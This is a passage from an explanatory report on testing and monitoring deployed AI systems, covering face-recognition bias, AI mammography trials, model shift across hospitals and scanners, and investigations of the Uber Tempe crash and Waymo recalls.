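The laboratory judged the software "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But it acknowledges that three people are far too few to reveal a difference in false alerts. At thresholds of 50 and below, the differences were significant. At 40, the false alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the laboratory had judged the same software not equitable. A higher threshold makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but the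 test does not show that it makes the rates equal across groups. Corsight AI (2026) presented the evaluation as confirmation of strong and consistent performance.

The threshold also mattered in a test of the software that British police used to search their national database. Quinn reported in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that, at a lower setting, the software returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The government replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence unless the test produced enough false matches to detect one.

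#### The laboratory and the street

The share of recruits recognised ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and varied more between days than between ethnic groups. All five days were bright and sunny. The recruits had been told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and their watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video. Real watchlists contain older photographs of people who may not want to be filmed.

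A Corsight system did much worse in a field test in Essex, where University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a police deployment. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, though false alerts were extremely rare, according to Roch Valley Radio's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. The two tests may have differed in software version, settings and camera positions as well as in photographs, so the gap between 89% and about 50% has no single established cause.

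Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system in Essex was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than people of other ethnicities. Essex Police suspended its deployments, then prepared to resume them after updating the software and revising its policies. The Cambridge figures describe the software before that update, so the force would need a new field test to know how many people the updated system misses.

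## Clinical trials and tests across hospitals

Tests of cars, weapon scanners and face recognition show how often a product responds correctly, but seldom whether people are better off with it. Medical researchers can test this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the system. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers with 44% fewer readings than those who worked without it. The trial used one model of X-ray machine and one version of the AI. In Scotland, a software upgrade to the X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women that a different AI flagged, although the AI had not changed.

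### A randomised trial in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram and recall a woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this routine with one in which AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

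*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the hospital's image system randomly assigned each woman to one of the two groups after her mammogram. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the program also marked suspicious spots. They made every decision themselves, but were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the alarm was obviously false.

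In the table, the recall and workload figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, and the counts of later cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
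| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they are often aggressive and reveal cancers that the screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial would have needed about eleven times as many women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

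The trial aimed only to show that fewer readings would not do much harm. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just within that limit.

#### What the sensitivity figures count

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but is hard to interpret. Randomisation should give both groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The sensitivity figures include only known cancers, so they leave out any slow-growing cancer that nobody noticed within two years.

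Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the one most likely to be harmless. The next screening round will provide better evidence. If AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, the AI group should then have fewer cancers than the other group.

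In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that the 7% of examinations with an AI score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers found in the AI group. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers. It may have missed others, since a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully. Counting interval cancers addresses this problem because the count includes cancers that both the program and the radiologist missed.

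#### Which scanners and readers

All the mammograms came from one model of GE machine, and Transpara version 1.7.0 scored them. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read them, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial supports using this program on this type of machine with readers like these. Less experienced radiologists might depend more on the scores or recall more healthy women.

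The trial does not support screening by AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also cannot separate the effect of the sorting from that of the scores and marks, because the AI group received all of them together. Its results do not include deaths from breast cancer.

Other ways of using AI have given different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares the Swedish trial with two prospective studies that did not randomise women. Cancer detection rose by 29% in the Swedish trial, by 4% in a study where AI replaced one of two radiologists, and by 14% in a Korean study where AI assisted a single radiologist. The review averages the three results but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

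A much larger German study shows why randomisation is valuable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it. If they used it more often for some kinds of mammogram than for others, part of the difference could come from that choice. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias only for differences that researchers recorded.

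### Why a model does worse at another hospital

Few hospitals can run their own trial, so most must judge a system by results from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well such results transfer. They trained the same type of network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They then tested each version on new X-rays from these hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

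| Training images from | New images from the same source | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Every model scored lower on images from other hospitals. Two of the five drops, both on images from Indiana, were small enough to be due to chance, since those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

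The highest score, 0.931, is the most misleading because the network could have raised it by recognizing where each X-ray came from. The researchers' labels showed pneumonia in about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would therefore give an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined images. Zech and colleagues trained a similar network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. When they tested the jointly trained pneumonia model on each source separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

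One clue to which hospital took an X-ray was the metal token that radiographers place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could also tell whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or from the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and their patients had different rates of pneumonia. Even a model trained and used at a single hospital can therefore learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease.

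To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of equal size and with the same overall rate of pneumonia, 5%, but varied the rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUROC was 0.739 in the usual test, on new images from those two hospitals, and 0.732 in Indiana, which was new to the model. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 in the usual test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

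The network is old, and software produced many of the labels by searching radiologists' written reports, with looser criteria at Mount Sinai, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. But the same problem could affect any model whose training images come from places with different rates of disease. A buyer can check for it by asking for results from hospitals that supplied no training data, reported separately for each hospital.

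Even testing a model across hospitals would miss some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model that learned to detect the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

### When the X-ray machine changes

A model that ranks images well can still flag far too many people if its threshold does not suit the local machines. In the Grampian region of Scotland, researchers ran a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but at its maker's preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The maker had trained Mia partly on images from the same brand of machine, but nobody had evaluated it on the machine model used there.

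The maker then used a sample of the local examinations to calculate a new threshold. With this threshold, the share of women Mia flagged jumped on a different date for each of four machines, matching the date of that machine's software upgrade. Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The upgrade is a convincing explanation because the timing matched on all four machines, Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate had hardly changed.

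The maker finally set separate thresholds for images from before (0.27) and after (0.43) the upgrade. The table compares the results on the 45,444 examinations not used to set thresholds. These examinations included 303 cancers that the screening service had found.

| | Cancers flagged | Share of all women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, maker's original threshold | 298 | 48.3% |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 277 | 13.0% |
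| First human reader | 261 | 5.4% |

The new thresholds cut false flags from about 21,600 to 5,600, but Mia missed 21 more cancers and still flagged more than twice as many women as the human reader. It would, however, have flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed. The test did not affect any woman's care, but in a live service an unnoticed upgrade could have filled the clinics with healthy women within weeks.

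Other products have shown similar shifts. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on examinations of 115,973 women from five British services. At the same settings, it recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older one. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) studied one commercial AI on three machines in Switzerland, using both a common threshold and a separate threshold for each machine.

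Setting a separate threshold for each machine requires enough cancers imaged on that machine. The Swiss study had 22,673 mammograms but only 130 cancers, or about 43 per machine if they were evenly spread. With 43 cancers, a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a confidence interval of roughly 77% to 97%. A small clinic would need years to collect that many, so it would have to pool images with other clinics that use the same machine and software version.

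### Images too poor to grade

Many medical systems reject images that are too blurred or dark to grade. This protects patients from unreliable labels, but somebody still has to examine the people whose images the system rejects.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's AI to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses had previously sent photographs of the eye to a specialist and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the AI could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

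In Thailand, a model that screened eye photographs for diabetic disease rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, but the model's developers had trained it on high-quality pictures. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so each unnecessary referral also took an appointment from someone else. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether the patient had to travel.

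AI systems reject fewer photographs under better conditions, but they still reject some. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked 4,537 photographs from a Google system that had screened more than 600,000 patients. The AI rejected 947 of the photographs (20.9%), while expert graders found 13.1% ungradable. The AI found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 photographs, fewer than it rejected.

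The AI rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of those of younger people, so older patients benefit less from its quick automatic results. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that do not open fully may explain the higher rejection rate.

Refusals can also make a system look more accurate than it is for all patients. Suppose 100 people have severe disease, and the AI refuses the photographs of 20 and flags 78 of the other 80. Its sensitivity on the images it accepts is 97.5%, but it has identified only 78 of the 100 people. If the clinic also refers the 20 with refused images and everyone attends, 98 see a specialist. If half of those 20 don't attend, only 88 do. A clinic therefore needs to know the sensitivity, the share of patients whose images are refused, and how many of those patients are later examined.

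In the Swedish trial, Transpara gave no score for 0.8% of examinations, and two radiologists read those as usual. Kelly and colleagues assume the same arrangement for Britain, where they calculate that about 7% of women would keep two human readers. This is easy to arrange where the human service still exists, but a hospital that dismisses its second readers because AI has replaced them would lose the option. The arrangement also requires enough specialists, who were scarce in Thailand from the start.

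### Checking accuracy before and after deployment

A hospital can run a system silently, so that it labels real images but nobody acts on the labels, and find a badly set threshold before it affects any patient. Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 London sites in 2023, using a threshold they had set with images from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked images as well as it had in the older data, so the threshold was the main problem.

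The flag rate is useful because it requires no diagnoses. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a week and its AI normally flags 6% of them. If the counts varied only by chance, most would fall between 45 and 75, so a jump to 120 would be obvious within a week. Real counts vary more because the mix of women changes. First-time attenders, for example, have no earlier images for comparison, and human readers recall a much higher share of them. Kelly and colleagues warn that a gradual change would be hard to detect because the London rates varied so much from week to week. Comparing the AI's rate with the human readers' rate for the same women removes some of this variation.

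The system can begin to miss more cancers without a noticeable change in its flag rate. If eight of the 1,000 women screened each week have cancer and the AI begins to miss three more of them, its flags fall only from 60 to 57. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the service would need about 85 confirmed cancers, or nearly three months of screening. It would have to wait much longer for the interval cancers.

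To measure accuracy directly, researchers in the Indian programme drew roughly 400 images at random from all uses of the AI about once a quarter, and three specialists graded each one. Over four and a half years, the AI's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as moderate, but the clinics referred moderate cases too, so Brant and colleagues report the rate of important misses as 0%.

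That zero comes from only 146 severe cases, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease, and 2% of that number is about 440. They also left out images on which the three specialists could not agree, which were probably among the hardest. Most of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, which had developed the system with the hospitals.

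One quarter's sample would contain only about 13 gradable severe cases. That sample could reveal a jump in refusals or false alarms, but an AI that had started missing one severe case in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. An average over several years can also hide a few bad months after a camera change. Monitors could learn more from the same number of gradings by sampling more heavily after any camera or software change, and by including more images from patients whom specialists later found to have severe disease.

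Researchers can use stored images to test an update to the AI before any patient depends on it. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the Swedish trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them and compare the labels with the known outcomes. These images can't be used to test an upgrade to the X-ray machine, because they came from the old one. After such an upgrade, a hospital needs new images, and it can have human readers check every examination until it has enough of them to set the threshold again.

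## Investigations of individual failures

A hospital can notice that its AI has begun to flag too many women without knowing why. Accident investigators start from a single failure and use recorded data to find the step that went wrong. In the best-documented failures of automated cars, the sensors usually detected the object. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 detected her more than five seconds before it hit her but kept changing how it classified her. Some Waymo robotaxis correctly stopped for school buses but then drove past them.

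These cases involve perception errors, in which the car's list of what is around it is wrong, and decision errors, in which the list is right but the car does the wrong thing. Prediction, the estimate of where each object will go next, comes between perception and decision and can fail even when every object is labeled correctly. A more accurate perception model would prevent only the perception errors.

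### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The SUV, with one employee in the driver's seat, had been approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h) and hit her at 39 mph. She died at the scene.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was over 100 metres away, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor fault or other failure during the trip.

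| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
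| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the changing labels led to these predictions. The software predicted an object's path from its typical goal and its tracking history, which was the series of places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the history. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along the lane, but the woman was walking across it.

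Objects labelled "other" had no goal at all. The software ignored them as obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.

The system had a "pedestrian" label, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing either. It could still predict their path from their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to her crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers had not allowed for that.

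A correct prediction would have left time to stop. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s², and the braking force could build up only gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, and it was still about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact.

The last label, "bicycle", was also wrong, since she was walking beside her bicycle, but it led the software to recognise the danger. She was in the car's lane by then, so a path along that lane meant a collision. In the simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, a model similarly braked for deer that it had labelled as pedestrians. The car in Tempe could have avoided the woman without identifying her correctly if it had kept track of where she was going.

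#### After the system recognised the danger

The car did not brake hard even then. Uber had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

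When the second was over, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Based on the Tempe police estimate of how hard the car could have braked on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 metres from its speed at 1.2 seconds before impact, when it was about 22 metres away. It might still not have stopped in time, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but immediate full braking would have made the impact much slower.

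The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the crash. Uber had recently stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Its findings treat the perception system's wrong labels as a limitation that Uber should have managed. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for an experimental system that everyone expected to make mistakes. But the second-by-second data are more useful than the probable cause for understanding why the perception system failed.

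Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash. The company told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is some evidence that the changes work, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the engineers revised it with this crash in mind.

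### Waymo and the school buses

Texas and other American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta, Georgia, stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to the students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October and describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

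Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This had caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the way.

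This was mainly a decision error. The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses, so they had apparently recognised them. The remedy was new software that ranks staying still for a school bus above keeping out of another vehicle's way. A test that compared only the labels before and after the August release might have missed the fault, because it came from a new prediction method combined with an old rule.

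Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and all affected cars received a correction between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more incidents. Its letter to Waymo of 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo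 refused, saying its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations.

Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, so these five violations do not prove that the correction failed. But incidents continued after that date. By late January the district had recorded 23, according to Education Week (2026).

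#### A wrong answer from a person

One of the later incidents, on the morning of 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A school bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a probable cause.

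The car had reacted correctly and sent the worker the right question, but the worker wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not said what the worker could see or why they gave that answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman estimates that the NTSB's final report will likely take 12 to 24 months.

Even a reliable worker's "No" may be too little evidence to drive on. Suppose the car's sensor data give an 80% probability that the signals are active, and the worker answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, whatever the car's estimate. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

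(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%.

So about one time in six, the car would drive past a bus that was loading or unloading children. The car could instead ask a second person, or wait until its sensors show that the stop arm has gone in. Waiting would usually take about a minute. These percentages are invented, and Waymo may combine the two sources of evidence differently, but the calculation shows why a human check needs to be very accurate when the car already has good reason to stop.

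Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so matching the drivers around it would have been a poor standard for the car.

#### Whether the correction worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the correction was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished updating the cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

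These incidents show that the correction did not end the problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query. Even if the correction had cut a constant rate of incidents by 70%, more than half of them would have come after it. The Austin figures suggest some improvement. The district counted 19 violations up to 20 November and four more in the next nine weeks, though those weeks included school holidays. The later incidents may also have had other causes. The one on 12 January resulted from a remote worker's wrong answer, which a correction to the car's priorities could not have prevented.

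### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in all 3,791 vehicles in the fleet, which might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The sensors and the perception model worked here, though with some uncertainty, since the report describes the water as "potentially" impassable. The fault was in the rule for acting on that uncertainty. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but it does not keep the car out of a flood. A car that stopped for every possible flood would be safer in this respect but would also block fast roads because of puddles.

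On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy did not change how the cars respond to water, so its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo predicts where the water will be. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to the cars giving too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves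 open whether each car made a perception error, a decision error or both.

Waymo updated its software to improve the recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow cars down when they detected that they might be in one. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

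California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. The state's motor vehicle department cited the construction zone incidents and a car that had tried to get past a police cruiser deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and it had no final remedy when it filed the recall. A second recall on the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed with a software update.

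Many of these incidents came in groups: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, others that reach it are likely to do the same. In an estimate of how often the software fails, the seven incidents of 18 May might therefore count as little more than one, like repeated video frames from a single drive, although construction workers still encountered seven cars. A company can also correct a shared fault in every car within days, as Waymo did after the school bus incidents.

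### A gun alert for a bag of crisps

A wrong label can also do harm after a person has corrected it. The American company Omnilert makes an AI detector that searches images from school security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, the detector flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

The school system's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal had also received the alert but did not know that the staff had cancelled it, and reported it to the police officer assigned to the school, who called for more police. They arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon. The principal described this sequence in a letter to families. The police said that officers had responded appropriately to the information they had at the time.

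Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, since it is designed to send possible threats to people for rapid checking. This is partly fair, because guns are so rare in schools that most alerts will be false, and the makers of such systems have to rely on a human check. In this case the check produced the right answer but did not stop the police response.

Sending the alert to the principal only after the security staff had confirmed it could have prevented the failure, but it would have delayed the response if the gun had been real. Alternatively, the school could have required anyone calling the police to confirm first that the alert was still active. Neither change requires a better perception model, although a better one would have made the situation less likely.

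### Where each case went wrong

The table shows what a test of the perception model alone might have revealed in each case. "Apparently" marks conclusions drawn from what the car did, because the official reports do not give the labels the model assigned.

| Case | Label or detection | What happened next | Would a test of labels reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Wrong and unstable | Wrong predictions, delayed braking, inattentive operator | Only the labels |
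| School buses, autumn 2025 | Apparently right | Cars moved off to clear the way | No |
| Baltimore County, October 2025 | Wrong | Staff cancelled the alert, but police still came | Only the label |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Apparently right but uncertain | Remote worker gave a wrong answer | No |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Signs not recognised | Cars entered construction zones | Yes |
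| Flooded road, April 2026 | Right but uncertain | Car slowed but did not stop | No |
| Bay Area closed lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Cars drove between cones | Perhaps |

Perfect labels would have prevented the Phoenix incidents, the alert over the crisps and probably the death in Tempe, but they would not have stopped the cars from moving off in front of school buses in autumn 2025.

The boundary between the two kinds of error is less clear when a label is uncertain. A more confident perception model might have established that the water was too deep, or that the bus's signals were active, and the car would not have needed a rule for doubtful cases. But no model is certain about everything, so the designer must decide what the car does when it is unsure. Uber's car delayed braking, and Waymo's slowed for the water and asked a person about the bus, responses that would all have been harmless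 if the alarm had been false.

Relying on a person to catch a system's errors also creates new ways to fail. The operator in Tempe was not looking, the worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer, and the reviewers in Baltimore County gave the right answer but the principal did not know about it. Researchers have to measure how often people make such mistakes in experiments, because three cases cannot show it.

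### Incidents and crash rates

Waymo answers criticism of individual incidents by citing its overall record. Axios reported that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is about 92% fewer. By the autumn of 2026, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes.

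The precision of these per-mile rates depends on how far the cars have driven. NHTSA put the total at 100 million miles in July 2025, with about two million more each week. That is enough to compare injury crashes, but far too little to measure a death rate precisely. The comparison is fair only if the human drivers covered similar roads at similar times. Freeways, for example, have few pedestrians, so human drivers who use them more will hit fewer pedestrians per mile for that reason alone.

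The crash rates and the incident reports can both be accurate. None of the school bus or closed-lane incidents that led to the recalls involved a collision, so they don't count toward a crash rate. A car could illegally pass every stopped school bus for years and keep a low crash rate, as long as no child stepped in front of it.

School bus violations, too, are better measured as a share of the stopped buses the cars encountered than per mile driven. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 26 million miles in the roughly 13 weeks covered by Austin's letter. The 19 violations come to fewer than one per million miles, but most of those miles were in other cities, and few of them involved a school bus. The violations averaged about 1.5 a week, so the failure rate would be 1.5% if Waymo cars in Austin encountered 100 stopped buses a week, and 0.15% if they encountered 1,000.

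Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses depends on how often its vehicles pass the buses improperly and how often human drivers do. Its safety board reviewed data on the human rate before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives neither rate.

### What is missing when only failures are investigated

One well-documented case can prove that a fault exists and show how it works, but not how often it occurs or how often it does no harm. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. On some of those drives, the software probably relabelled pedestrians and dropped their tracking history, and nobody was hurt because the car was slower, the pedestrian was farther away or the operator was watching. Nobody investigates uneventful drives, so the crash report cannot show what share of relabelled pedestrians were in danger.

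To find out whether changing labels make crashes more likely, researchers would need to compare the Tempe crash with a sample of ordinary drives. If labels changed just as often when the car responded correctly, the changes alone would not explain the failure. The evidence that they contributed to the crash comes from the software's design, which discarded an object's tracking history each time its label changed. This evidence is strong for that system but has little bearing on systems that keep the history.

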